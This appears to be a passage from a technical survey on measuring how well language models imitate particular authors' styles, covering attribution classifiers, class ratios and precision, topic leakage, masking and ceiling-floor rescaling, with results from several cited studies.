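| Method | Reuters, 10 authors | Reuters, 50 authors | Blogs, 10 authors | Blogs, 50 authors | Books, 30 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Wegmann's embedding | 18.2 | 4.3 | 40.7 | 15.6 | 5.0 |
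| StyleDistance | 20.6 | 8.0 | 52.3 | 15.4 | 11.7 |
| BERT classifier | 84.0 | 65.7 | 65.4 | 59.7 | 42.8 |
| STAR, fine-tuned | 91.8 | 67.3 | 73.4 | 65.4 | 53.3 |
| Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | 86.0 | 67.3 | 93.7 | 65.3 | 75.7 |
| EDITORS | 96.3 | 80.4 | 95.7 | 83.8 | 82.3 |

The test with 50 journalists used 750 articles, so an accuracy near 80% has a margin of error of about three points. The 13-point gain over ordinary fine-tuning is much larger than that. Averaged over the five tests, the gain ranged from 3 points when the main model was Microsoft's Phi-4-mini to 19 when it was Google's Gemma 2.

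The table also leaves out two strong methods. The n-gram classifier of Tyo and colleagues reached 76.7% on articles by 50 Reuters journalists, and the per-author models of Huang, Murakami and Grieve reached 83.6% on posts by 50 bloggers. Those tests used different splits of the texts, and the choice of bloggers may differ too, but the results suggest that EDITORS leads the best earlier methods by much less than it appears to in the table.

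The accuracy of EDITORS also depends on more than style. Before step 5, the team briefly trains an adapter on the original passages, with nothing removed, and uses it as the starting point. Without this warm-up, accuracy on the 50 journalists was 66.8%, no better than ordinary fine-tuning. Wang, Lau and colleagues acknowledge that attribution can benefit from cues about topic and time.

### Why content-independent embeddings fail on Reuters articles

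Wegmann's embedding and StyleDistance, both designed to ignore content, scored about 20% or less on the Reuters articles. This is probably mainly because each journalist has a beat, so the content of an article is strong evidence of who wrote it. When Wang, Lau and colleagues gave EDITORS only the plain facts from the Reuters articles, without the journalists' wording, it still identified the right journalist out of 50 for 52.8% of the articles. Its accuracy was 33.7% for the 50 bloggers and 27.2% for the 30 book authors.

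Wegmann's embedding responds to habits such as leaving out the final full stop, and StyleDistance was trained on features such as emojis and contractions. These habits differ between bloggers but vary little in edited agency news, which fits the much higher scores on ten bloggers, 40.7% and 52.3%. The comparison may also be uneven, because the paper lists the two embeddings separately from the methods fine-tuned for the task.

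Despite their low scores, these embeddings can still be useful for judging imitations. If every imitation tells the same story, the content doesn't indicate which author is being imitated, so a test can ignore it without losing useful information. But an embedding that barely distinguishes one Reuters journalist from another can't show that a generated article resembles one of them in particular.

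### From human texts to generated ones

All four designs work on generated text without modification. In the standard protocol, researchers train the classifier only on human texts, then test it on held-out human texts to find the ceiling on accuracy. They then run the unchanged classifier on the imitations. The share it assigns to the intended target author is the transfer accuracy.

The training data excludes generated texts. If the examples of Proust included imitations by GPT-4o, the classifier might learn to associate GPT-4o's own habits with Proust.

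A classifier's accuracy on generated text has to be judged against its accuracy on genuine text, which differs between kinds of text. Wang and colleagues, who had GPT-4o and other models imitate 400 everyday writers, first tested their classifiers on genuine texts. The right author was among the top five guesses for 95.5% of blog posts but only 79.8% of emails. If the classifiers then placed the imitated author in the top five for 78% of generated texts, that would nearly match their accuracy on genuine emails but fall well short of their accuracy on genuine blog posts.

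### Proust, Céline and Yourcenar

*Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (May 2026) follows this protocol closely. Its human texts are 96 excerpts each from Proust's *Du côté de chez Swann*, Céline's *Voyage au bout de la nuit* and Yourcenar's *Mémoires d'Hadrien*. The researchers trained a character n-gram classifier on 80% of the excerpts and held back the other 20% to check it. The classifier correctly identified the author of 56 of the 58 held-back excerpts (96.6%).

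The imitations were based on 96 short French texts by Stéphane Tufféry, all about the same bus journey in Paris. GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote each text in the style of each novelist, using a prompt that named the author and the book but gave no samples. The resulting 864 imitations formed the test set. Since every author's set tells the same story, the classifier can't use the subject to tell the authors apart.

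Transfer accuracy was 66.4%, twice the chance level of 33.3%. It varied widely by author and model:

| Texts | Proust | Céline | Yourcenar | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back human excerpts | 94.7% | 94.7% | 100% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 49.0% | 54.2% | 64.6% | 55.9% |
| Mistral Large | 84.4% | 81.2% | 62.5% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 46.9% | 81.2% | 74.0% | 67.4% |
| All imitations | 60.1% | 72.2% | 67.0% | 66.4% |

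Each combination of model and author has 96 texts, so differences of less than about ten points could be due to chance, but Mistral's lead on Proust is far larger.

The drop from 96.6% to 66.4% makes the imitations look worse than they were. The held-back excerpts come from the same three books as the training excerpts, so names such as "Swann" can help the classifier identify them. The imitations, which rewrite a bus journey, lack these clues. Testing the classifier on other books by the same authors would give a fairer ceiling.

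The classifier assigned 107 of the 288 Proust imitations to Yourcenar and 73 of the Yourcenar imitations to Proust, but it rarely assigned either to Céline, who wrote in a colloquial, spoken style. A model that wrote formal literary French might therefore have many of its texts labeled Proust or Yourcenar without closely imitating either writer. Running the classifier on Tufféry's originals could test this. If it labeled half of them Yourcenar, a score of 67% for Yourcenar would be much weaker evidence of successful imitation.

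A second classifier, which used only function words, ranked the models differently on the same texts. It was less accurate on human excerpts (82.8%) and on imitations (53.4%). Mistral still came first overall, but GPT-4o rose from 64.6% to 85.4% on Yourcenar and overtook Gemini there. Which model imitated Yourcenar best therefore depended on the classifier's features.

### When no candidate fits

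The classifier in the French study chose from a closed list of three authors, Proust, Céline and Yourcenar, so it would have attributed even a recipe or a weather forecast to one of them. *ALMs* states more generally that every attribution method depends on how complete its list of candidates is.

A classifier can give an author a high probability even when the text fits that author poorly. Suppose a neural classifier gives three authors the scores 2, 0 and 0 for one text, and −4, −6 and −6 for another. The second text fits all three badly. But softmax, which converts the scores to probabilities, depends only on the differences between them, so the first author gets a probability of 79% both times. That figure means only that the first author fits better than the other two.

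Imitations often differ from the writing they imitate. For four of the six models that Gupta and Ishihara tested, including GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, the generated reviews mostly lay in different regions of the embedding space from the reviews written by the people they imitated. A closed-list classifier would still have assigned every generated review to one of the reviewers, in some cases to the person it imitated.

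A reject option allows a text to be assigned to none of the candidate authors. A set of yes-or-no classifiers, one per author, already has this option because all of them can return "no". In nearest-neighbor lookup, the researcher sets a maximum distance for a match, like the verification thresholds for style embeddings. With a single classifier for all authors, the researcher has to set a minimum raw score or add a class for "other authors".

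Per-author language models are harder to adapt, because a maximum perplexity based on human texts would probably accept too many imitations. Huang, Murakami and Grieve point out that generated text is usually more predictable to language models than human text. It may be fairer to measure how much better an author's model predicts a text than the base model it came from.

Allowing a classifier to reject every candidate author can greatly change the result. For example, a closed-list classifier might assign 70 of 100 imitations of a novelist to her. If the researcher then sets a similarity threshold that 95% of her own unseen chapters meet, only 25 of the imitations might meet it. In that case, 70 imitations were closer to her writing than to any other candidate's, but only 25 were as close as her own chapters normally are.

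Declining to answer marks a case as uncertain, whereas a rejection is a definite verdict that nobody on the list fits. In the PAN competitions, a long-running series of authorship contests, a program could decline to answer by giving a pair of texts a score of exactly 0.5.

A stricter limit for accepting a text as the author's rejects more imitations but also more of the author's genuine texts, so a study should report how many of each the limit accepts. It should also test the limit on texts by human writers outside the candidate list, because a limit that rejects the other candidates' texts may still accept theirs.

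## How the training ratio changes a classifier's accuracy

The phrase "training ratio" can refer to four different things about an author classifier's data:

- the proportion of texts by the target author to texts by other people
- the proportion of human texts to generated ones
- the division of the texts between training and testing
- the amount of text per author

Any of these can change a reported score, even if the imitations stay exactly the same.

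### The target author's texts and other people's

Take a yes-or-no classifier for one novelist, and a test set with three texts by other people for each of hers. Some newswire classifiers use this 1:3 ratio too. A program that always answers "no" is right 75% of the time, so an accuracy of 78% would mean very little. Three other measures are more informative:

- Recall is the share of the author's own texts that get a "yes".
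- Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of other people's texts that get a "no".

The program that always answers "no" has a recall of 0% and a balanced accuracy of 50%, whatever the ratio.

Precision depends heavily on the ratio. Suppose a classifier says "yes" to 90% of the novelist's texts and, wrongly, to 5% of other people's. With 100 texts by her and 300 by others, it gives 90 correct and 15 incorrect "yes" answers, so its precision is 90/105, or 86%. Here is the same classifier at three test ratios:

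| Her texts to others' | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 95% | 92.5% | 50% |
| 1:3 | 86% | 93.8% | 75% |
| 1:99 | 15% | 95.0% | 99% |

Accuracy rises slightly down the table while precision collapses. Balanced accuracy is 92.5% in every row.

The ratio in the training data affects the probabilities that a classifier outputs. If half of the training texts are the author's, the scores assume that half of all new texts are hers as well. When the true proportion is different, a standard formula corrects the score:

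new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / training prior odds)

The odds for a probability p are p / (1 − p). The prior odds are the ratio of the target author's texts to other people's, which is 1 at 1:1 and 1/3 at 1:3. Suppose a classifier trained at 1:1 gives a text a score of 0.75, which is odds of 0.75/0.25 = 3. Adjusting the score to 1:3 multiplies those odds by the new prior odds divided by the old, giving 3 × (1/3)/1 = 1, or a probability of 0.5. At 1:99, the probability would be about 0.03.

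The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which says that the odds that the author wrote a text equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how much more probable the text's features are if the author wrote it than if someone else did. It does not depend on how many texts each person contributed, so one set of prior odds can replace another. Some forensic methods that Wang describes report the likelihood ratio itself, so readers can apply their own prior odds.

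The correction multiplies every text's odds by the same number, so the ranking of the texts, and therefore the AUC, stays the same, but some texts move across the cut-off. The correction works only if the original scores are accurate probabilities and the "other people" are of the same kind in training and in use. A classifier trained on rival novelists and then applied to machine imitations does not meet the second condition.

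The training ratio can change whether an imitation passes. If a classifier trained at 1:1 gives an imitation a score of 0.6, it passes a cut-off of 0.5, but an otherwise equivalent classifier trained at 1:3 would give it about 0.33 and reject it. Two studies could therefore report different transfer accuracies for the same texts. Setting the cut-off to accept a fixed share of the author's own unseen texts avoids this problem.

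### Whether more negatives help

Adding texts by other people also gives the classifier more to learn from, but how much this helps depends on the type of classifier. The effect is clearest in a related task, deciding whether papers signed with the same name have the same author. *The impact of imbalanced training data on machine learning* (2018) varied the ratio of matching to non-matching pairs in training from 1:1 to about 1:15. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, improved as non-matching pairs were added, while the recall of two simpler classifiers tended to level off or fall.

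Researchers can also keep all the negatives and use class weights. At 1:3, for example, each of the author's texts can count three times in the loss. The scores are then similar to those from training at 1:1, so any prior correction should use 1:1 as the training ratio.

In verification, where each training example is a pair of texts, different-author pairs greatly outnumber same-author pairs unless the researcher adjusts the mix. *Same or Different?* (2023) gives the example of ten authors with 100 texts each, which form 499,500 pairs, about one in ten of them by the same author. The paper recommends training on equal numbers of each kind. *Self-Calibrating Neural-Probabilistic Model for Authorship Verification Under Covariate Shift* (2021) used about 30% same-author pairs, because most of the fan-fiction writers in its data had contributed only a few texts.

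The training method can also set the ratio. *Contrastive Learning for Authorship Verification* (2026) compares a pair classifier trained on equal numbers of same-author and different-author pairs with a contrastive network trained using every other author in the batch as a negative. Contrastive networks output similarities rather than probabilities, so the prior correction does not apply to their outputs directly.

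### Changing only the test ratio

Wen, Guo and Zhang (2024) showed in *AIDBench* how much the test ratio matters by itself. They gave language models pairs of opinion articles from the *Guardian* and asked whether the same person had written both. Same-author pairs covered different topics and different-author pairs shared a topic, so judging by topic would give the wrong answer. Each test had 200 pairs, and they did not train the models on the task.

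The table shows the results for GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since overtaken. The precision and recall are averages over three runs, and the last two columns follow from them:

| Same-author to different-author pairs | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150:50 | 90.2% | 48.7% | 58% | 66% |
| 100:100 | 74.2% | 51.3% | 67% | 67% |
| 50:150 | 45.5% | 55.3% | 72% | 67% |

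Precision fell by half and accuracy rose by 14 points, but balanced accuracy hardly moved, so the model was about equally good at the task each time. In the evenly split test, it wrongly accepted about 18% of different-author pairs. If that rate and the recall had stayed the same, precision would have been 90% at 150:50 and 49% at 50:150, close to what the team observed.

GPT-4-turbo had better precision than random guessing when same-author pairs were scarce, although Wen and colleagues concluded that the models did worse than random. With 50 same-author pairs and 150 different-author pairs, random answers would have a precision of 25%, and GPT-4-turbo reached 45.5%. Two of the other four models did fall below 25%. Another of the four, Baichuan2, answered "same author" for nearly every pair. Its recall was at least 95% in all three tests, and its precision was 75%, 51% and 25%, almost exactly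 the share of same-author pairs in each test.

### Human texts and generated texts

Researchers usually judge imitations with a classifier trained only on human texts. Those who want to catch forgeries sometimes add generated texts as "no" examples. But if every "yes" example is human and every "no" example is generated, the classifier can succeed by recognizing machine writing, without learning anything about the author.

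The training sets of Dube (2025), in *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation*, illustrate the difference. The "yes" examples were 369 emails by one employee of the energy company Enron. Dube combined them with three sets of "no" examples:

1. The same 369 emails, rewritten by GPT-4 in the tone of the *New York Times*.
2. 369 emails by other Enron employees.
3. Both of these sets plus 279 fraudulent emails from an outside source, 1,017 in all.

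GPT-4's versions were longer and more formal than the originals. A classifier trained on the first set could do well by checking for formality, and might then accept any colleague's short, casual email. With the second set, the classifier has to tell people apart. The third set has 369 positive examples and 1,017 negative ones, so always answering "no" would be right 73% of the time.

Dube reports high accuracy for a neural network in a range of conditions, but trained and tested it separately on each combination of conditions. A high score with GPT-4's rewrites therefore does not show that the classifier recognizes the employee's style. Running it on other people's emails would test this directly.

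Other studies use only human and generated texts, so their results show only whether generated text is detectable. *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026) trained classifiers to separate real texts by Walt Whitman, William Wordsworth, Barack Obama and Donald Trump from imitations by language models. *Investigating Wit, Creativity, and Detectability of Large Language Models* (Buz, Frost and colleagues, 2024) used equal numbers of human and generated one-line observations in the style of a Reddit forum. The human examples came from a whole community, so the classifier could not have learned any individual's style.

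In *Forging the Forger*, Corbara and Moreo (2024) tested whether adding imitations as "no" examples improves an author classifier. For each author, they generated ten times as many imitations as there were genuine training passages, up to 1,000. This greatly changed the ratio of "yes" to "no" examples. In a set of emails by three people, each author had on average 30 passages against 60 by the other two. Adding the imitations changed the ratio from 1:2 to 1:12, and five-sixths of the "no" examples were then machine-made.

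Corbara and Moreo's most relevant test used tweets, half of them by bots imitating the human authors. They used a support vector machine as the classifier and tried six ways of generating extra training examples. The best raised balanced accuracy from about 69% to 71%, and the worst lowered it to 67%. On the set of emails, imitations from a small version of GPT-2 raised F1 from 0.28 to 0.40 but lowered balanced accuracy from 62% to 58%, so whether they helped depended on the measure. Corbara and Moreo judged the benefits "too sporadic" for practical use.

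*Forged-GAN-BERT* reports better results from adding novels forged by ChatGPT to the training data. The task was to recognize forged novels, so its classifier could legitimately use signs of machine writing as evidence.

Few experiments vary the human-to-generated ratio directly. Corbara and Moreo compared only two conditions, with and without imitations. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) varied the ratio for detectors of machine text. It started with about 1.8 million generated texts and 5,261 human ones, roughly 340:1, then reduced the number of generated texts to 5,261. The AUC changed by at most 0.001 for two types of classifier and 0.018 for a third. Class size hardly affects AUC, but accuracy would have been useless at the original ratio because always answering "machine" would be right 99.7% of the time.

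No one seems to have yet trained the same author classifier at several ratios, such as 1:1, 1:3 and 1:10, and scored each version on the same imitations.

### Training texts and test texts

Many studies train on 80% of their texts and test on the other 20%. A larger training share usually makes the classifier more accurate but leaves fewer texts for testing it. In Dube's smaller sets, 20% of the employee's emails is about 74. If the classifier accepts 90% of those, the margin of error is about seven percentage points. With a 90:10 split, the margin would be about ten points.

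Cross-validation avoids this trade-off. For their tests on human posts, Jones and colleagues divided the data into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set once.

Whether a researcher splits up passages or whole works can matter more than the training ratio. Corbara and Moreo cut documents into 100-token passages before dividing the passages into training and test sets. Passages from the same Victorian novel could therefore end up in both sets, and the novel's subject matter could help the classifier. *The Importance of Suppressing Domain Style in Authorship Analysis* (2020) avoids this by keeping all the passages from a story in the same set.

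### How much text an author needs

The best-known minimum sample lengths come from *Does Size Matter?* (Eder, 2010). Eder drew random samples of 500 to 20,000 words from each of 63 English novels and recorded how often Burrows's Delta attributed them to the right author. Accuracy rose steeply and leveled off at about 5,000 words. Eder called the results below 3,000 words "simply disastrous". The minimum was 5,000 to 10,000 words for other collections of novels, about 3,500 for English and Latin poetry, and about 2,500 for Latin prose.

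Continuous passages did worse than random words from the whole book, perhaps because dialogue and narration use different words. A generated text is a continuous passage, so these minimums are probably too low for it.

Seven years later, Eder's *Short Samples in Authorship Attribution* found that the minimum sample length varies from book to book. In a new collection of 100 English novels, fewer than 2,000 words were enough for many of them, including Henry James's *The Ambassadors*. For John Galsworthy's *Saint's Progress*, accuracy never stabilized, and the method misattributed Robert Louis Stevenson's *Catriona* at every length. Part of the improvement may come from the design, since Eder shortened every text in the collection in 2010 but only the one being tested in 2017.

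Nobody can know in advance whether an anonymous text is more like *The Ambassadors* or *Catriona*. Eder therefore suggests drawing 100 samples from the text and checking whether they are all attributed to the same author. The Simpson index, a measure of this agreement, is the sum of the squares of each candidate's share of the attributions. It is 1 if all the samples are attributed to one author and 0.5 if they are split evenly between two. A low value suggests that the attribution is unreliable.

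The length of the disputed text and the amount of known writing are separate requirements. *Authorship Attribution through Function Word Adjacency Networks* (2014) varied both. With 20,000 words of known writing per author, its method was reasonably accurate for small groups of candidates. With 5,000 words, it was acceptably accurate only for choosing between two authors, and only if the disputed text had at least 10,000 words.

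A large amount of known writing by an author can make up for a short disputed text. *Open Set Authorship Attribution toward Demystifying Victorian Periodicals* (2019) reached near-perfect accuracy on passages of 50 sentences, or about 1,100 words, when it had at least three books by each novelist for training. *The Importance of Suppressing Domain Style in Authorship Analysis* used passages of only 500 words, but its neural network needed about 100,000 words per author in each of the two story worlds it compared. Wang cites a neural classifier for tweets that chose among 50 authors with 54% accuracy when trained on 50 tweets per author and 76% when trained on 1,000.

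The most direct evidence for generated text comes from Jones and colleagues, who varied the number of genuine posts used to train the classifier and then tested it on GPT-2's imitations. A random forest gave fairly stable results. BERT did very poorly with few posts and overtook the random forest on human texts at about 150 to 200 posts per author, but it needed more posts to assign imitations to their targets at a high rate. A researcher who used only 150 posts could therefore conclude that the imitations were poor, even though they would be convincing with 300.

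Uneven amounts of text per author also affect how a study should average its results. When Desai and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2 to identify who wrote Reddit comments, it was right for 31% of comments. Its accuracy averaged over users was 24%, because the most active users were easier to identify and also supplied more of the comments.

### How much text the imitator needs

The language model that imitates an author also needs training text. Liu, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) measured how much it needs in *Customizing Large Language Model Generation Style using Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, using a method they call StyleTunedLM. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Meta's Llama 2 (2023) on each of ten novelists, including Austen, Wodehouse and Woolf. They also trained a BERT classifier to identify which of the ten novelists wrote a 256-token excerpt.

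The team then gave the models 100 short openings to continue for 256 tokens each. GPT-4 had written half of the openings, and the others were the first few words of sentences in books held back from training. The classifier assigned each continuation to one of the ten novelists. Here are the averages for four amounts of training text per author:

| Training text for the imitator | Assigned to the right novelist | Cosine similarity to the author |
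|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens (5%) | 11% | 0.57 |
| 28,000 tokens (35%) | 44% | 0.74 |
| 56,000 tokens (70%) | 81% | 0.92 |
| 80,000 tokens (100%) | 88% | 0.95 |

Every row uses the same classifier, so the table shows the effect of the imitator's training data, not how much data a classifier needs. Chance is 10%, so the model trained on 4,000 tokens had no measurable success.

Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that a model needs a large amount of an author's text. But they trained every model for three passes over its data, so models with less text also got less training. At 256 tokens per excerpt, the smallest run processed about 47 excerpts, counting repeats, and the largest about 940. More passes over the same 4,000 tokens might have worked better. When they put five excerpts, or 1,280 tokens, in the prompt of an untuned Llama 2, the classifier named the right novelist for 69% of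 the continuations. Jones and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 for 500 steps regardless of the amount of data, found that models trained on 50 posts produced imitations nearly as convincing as those from models trained on 250.

The gains at the top of the table may also reflect something besides style. Accuracy doubled between 28,000 and 80,000 tokens, but the models did not get better at predicting the authors' unseen books (perplexity went from 12.68 to 12.72). Characters' names may explain some of the difference. In a separate test with openings designed to produce names, 61% of the names from the Austen model also appeared in its training books. When the researchers prevented the models from learning names, accuracy in this test fell from 100% to 76% for Austen and from 100% to 90% for Wodehouse. They call the effect on style minimal, but removing names changed the classifier's verdict on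 about a quarter of the Austen texts.

### What a study should report

A reader can interpret a classifier's score only if the study gives the numbers behind it:

- the number of texts by the target author, by other people and by each language model, separately for training and testing
- any class weights or resampling, and the ratio at which the researchers set the cut-off
- recall and the share of other people's texts that the classifier wrongly accepts, with separate figures for human and generated texts
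- the number of words per author in training and the length of the tested texts
- whether texts from one book or conversation could appear in both training and testing
- whether the averages are over texts or over authors
- the amount of text and the number of training steps for a fine-tuned imitator

Recall and the rate of wrong acceptances are useful because readers can use them to calculate precision at any other ratio. In the balanced *AIDBench* test, GPT-4-turbo recognized 51% of same-author pairs and wrongly accepted about 18% of different-author pairs. If only one pair in 100 had the same author, about 3% of its "same author" verdicts would be right.

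## Separating style from topic and from copied text

Author classifiers learn topic along with style, so a language model can score well without writing much like its target author. If the model repeats the names of a novelist's characters, or phrases from her books, the classifier may attribute the text to her even though the rest of the prose is nothing like hers. A researcher has to find out how much of a high score comes from topic and how much from copying before calling it a success.

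### What a classifier recognizes in scientific abstracts

In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of topic on abstracts of papers about AI and machine learning. They collected 1,232 papers by 203 first authors, none published after 2022, so that modern chatbots could not have written the abstracts. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, condensed each paper into a bulleted outline and wrote new abstracts from the outlines.

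The classifier was a nearest-neighbor lookup that chose the author of at least two of the three closest abstracts, or of the single closest if all three had different authors. The table shows how often it named the target author:

| Whose paper the abstract describes | Who or what wrote the abstract | Attributed to the target author |
|---|---|---|
| The target author's | The target author | 53.2% |
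| The target author's | Fine-tuned model, shown three of the author's abstracts | 49.8% |
| The target author's | Untuned model, told nothing about the author | 31.0% |
| Someone else's | Fine-tuned model, shown three of the target author's abstracts | 0.3% |
| Someone else's | Untuned model, told nothing about the author | 0.0% |
| (random guessing) | | 0.5% |

The classifier attributes 53.2% of real abstracts to the correct author. That is about a hundred times the chance level, so it clearly recognizes authors, but even perfect imitations would score only about 53%.

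The 31.0% figure matters most for judging imitations. The untuned model wrote in its usual style and had no information about the author, yet the classifier identified the right author about 60 times as often as chance. Researchers tend to write several papers on one line of work, so the subject alone is often enough to identify them. The outlines may also have passed some of the author's technical terms to the model.

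Fine-tuning and the three sample abstracts together added 18.8 points. Some of this gain could come from copying, because the fine-tuned model reads the samples and can reuse their phrasing. Some could also come from writing more like a human researcher in general. One could check this by counting how often the classifier names the paper's real author for the abstracts in the fourth row, which describe one person's paper in another person's style. If that figure were also near 50%, the samples would have contributed little that was specific to their author.

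The 0.3% has two possible explanations. The classifier may fail to recognize an author who writes about an unfamiliar subject, or the model may fail to reproduce an author's style when writing about such a subject. Popp and colleagues could not tell which was true. Testing the classifier on real texts by the same people on other subjects would help, because if it failed on those too, its results on the imitations would be unreliable.

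### Ceiling, floor and the rescaled score

These results supply a ceiling, the 53.2% for real abstracts, and a floor, the 31.0% for abstracts written without the author's style. A rescaled score gives an imitation's position between them:

rescaled score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For the fine-tuned model, this ratio is (49.8 − 31.0) / (53.2 − 31.0) = 18.8 / 22.2 = 0.85. If chance were the floor, the ratio would be 0.94 for this model and 0.58 for the untuned model, which had no information about the author.

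The team repeated the test on 328 authors whose writing neither the models nor the classifier had seen in training. The table also includes a hypernetwork, a network that converts the three samples into extra weights for the writing model:

| System | Seen authors | Rescaled | Unseen authors | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real abstracts (ceiling) | 53.2% | 1 | 41.5% | 1 |
| Fine-tuned, samples in the prompt | 49.8% | 0.85 | 37.5% | 0.78 |
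| Hypernetwork | 36.5% | 0.25 | 31.4% | 0.46 |
| Untuned, no author information (floor) | 31.0% | 0 | 22.9% | 0 |
| Untuned, samples in the prompt | 28.1% | −0.13 | 18.3% | −0.25 |

Copied phrases are a less likely explanation for the hypernetwork's smaller gain, because the hypernetwork receives only style embeddings of the samples, not their text. The fine-tuned model scored high but wrote much worse than the untuned model. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the fine-tuned model's abstracts to the real ones 38% of the time, compared with 98% for the untuned model's. The team also found frequent repetition in the fine-tuned model's writing.

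Popp and colleagues warn that neither end of the scale isolates style or content. Real abstracts contain the author's topics as well as style, and the untuned model's abstracts contain the model's own habits, which may make them harder to attribute to anyone. Scores can also fall below the floor, as the negative values in the last row show.

The rescaled score is also imprecise, because the ceiling was estimated from 203 abstracts and has a margin of error of about seven points. If the true ceiling were 60.2%, the fine-tuned model would score 0.64 instead of 0.85, and if it were 46.2%, the model would score 1.24.

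### Testing on unseen topics

A common way to control for topic is to train a classifier on some topics and test it on others. This is often less effective than it seems because of topic leakage, where test topics share content with training topics despite having different labels. Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024), in *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*, give the example of restaurants and cooking. They also found leakage in a large collection of fan fiction that treats each source story as a separate topic, so a random split could put *X-Men: Evolution* in the training data and *X-Men: The Movie* in the test data.

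To test how well topic alone could indicate authorship, researchers masked the most frequent words, which are mostly grammatical, and compared the texts by their remaining words. On supposedly unseen topics, this method had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.97 for a character n-gram method that used the full text.

Their remedy, HITS, selects a smaller set of topics that differ more from each other:

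1. Represent each topic by the average of its texts' vectors, using an embedding that reflects meaning.
2. Start with the topic that is least similar to the others on average.
3. For each remaining topic, multiply its average similarity to the chosen topics by its highest similarity to any one of them.
4. Add the topic with the lowest product, and repeat step 3 until there are enough topics (70 in the main tests).

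On the HITS selection, the topic-only method's overall score, an average of four measures, fell from 0.874 to 0.852, while the n-gram method's hardly changed (0.927 to 0.926). The topic-only method still had an AUC of 0.95, so either a lot of leakage remained or an author's content words are themselves good evidence of authorship.

A harder test switches the authors' topics between training and testing. If one author wrote about football in the training texts and another about music, the test uses the first author's texts on music and the second's on football. A classifier that relies on topic will then name the wrong author. In one experiment that Wang cites, swapping the training and test domains cut the accuracy of a classifier based on three-character sequences from 100% to 44.6%.

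### Neutral summaries as prompts

In many studies, researchers ask a model to recreate a text the author wrote, then compare the result with the original. The prompt has to convey the content without the author's phrasing, or the model can score well by repeating the prompt. Popp and colleagues used outlines, and others use lists of plain facts.

Even a neutral summary keeps some of the original wording. In *SeenRef*, Jung and An (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 summarize 294 comments from a Korean Wikipedia discussion forum as bullet points, which kept 30.6% of the original words. For each commenter, they trained an adapter on up to eight other comments. The adapted model then wrote a new version of the original comment from its bullets.

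Jung and An measured the result with chrF, which scores shared character sequences from 0 to 100. The model's comments scored 27.9 against the real ones, and the bullet lists alone scored the same. The adapted model scored 1.5 points lower than the untuned model, but 2.4 points higher after they removed the bullets' words from both texts.

A neutral summary also keeps the topic, which can identify the author. The EDITORS classifier, for example, could identify many Reuters journalists from plain facts alone. A researcher can remove this clue by giving the model the same outline for every target author, as the French study did with its bus journey.

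### Masking names and content words

Names are the easiest clue to mask. A researcher can replace every character and place name with a placeholder before running the classifier. The earlier tests on Austen imitations showed that names can account for a good part of a high score.

*POSNoise* (2020) replaces most nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with part-of-speech tags but keeps function words, punctuation and linking words such as "however". With the tags written out, "However, the detective opened the letter and she smiled" becomes "However, the NOUN VERB the NOUN and she VERB". An earlier method, TextDistortion, replaces infrequent words with uniform symbols, which can also remove useful grammatical words. According to *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric*, POSNoise did better in 34 of 42 comparisons and raised accuracy by up to 10%.

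Masking suits methods that count words or characters. It is riskier with neural embeddings, because the networks were trained on ordinary sentences and may handle a string of tags badly. For this reason, *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) masked generated texts for its non-neural tests but not for its neural ones. When a masked non-neural test and an unmasked neural test give different results for the same imitation, the cause may be the masking rather than the type of method.

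Masking does not remove every trace of topic. Wang cites a study of two Greek newspaper writers in which the frequencies of four of ten common function words varied significantly with topic.

### Topic-matched comparison authors

Topic is much less useful to a classifier if the other candidates write about the same things as the target author. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, measured the effect using Bible translations in place of authors, because translations express the same content in different words. They trained classifiers to tell translations apart and varied how many passages the translations had in common. Their measure of overlap is:

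α = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S)

H(S) is the uncertainty about which translation a text comes from. I(C; S) is how much of that uncertainty disappears once the passage is known. At α = 0, no passage appears in more than one translation's training texts, so the content gives the answer away. At α = 1, every translation supplies the same passages, so content is no help. At α = 0.4, 40% of each translation's passages are shared. With two translations, where guessing is right half of the time, the accuracies were:

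| Overlap in training | Tested with no shared passages | Tested with all passages shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.9% | 55.3% |
| 0.4 | 84.2% | 75.5% |
| 0.8 | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| 1 | 87.4% | 86.7% |

The first classifier did little better than guessing once content stopped predicting the answer, even though it has the best score in the table and would do very well in an ordinary test. Its internal vectors also held a lot of information about content. A simple linear method could use them to find the same passage in another translation more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for the vectors of the classifier trained on fully shared passages.

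Different authors rarely write the same content, so researchers look for people who write about similar things, such as journalists on the same beat. Agarwal and colleagues used a test in which the correct match for a query is a text by the same author that differs in both topic and genre. One query gives instructions for making a curtain tie-back, and the correct match is the same person's news report on earthquakes in Turkey and Syria. The wrong answers include someone else's instructions for making a rug and another person's report on a war.

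The choice of wrong answers matters in training too. Agarwal and colleagues trained a network to compare such pairs of texts and found that it did worse if every wrong answer resembled the query. In their training data, the right answer was always on a different topic from the query, so the network could probably have succeeded by choosing the text least like the query. The best mix of wrong answers also included random texts and texts that resembled the right answer.

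### Checking for copied text

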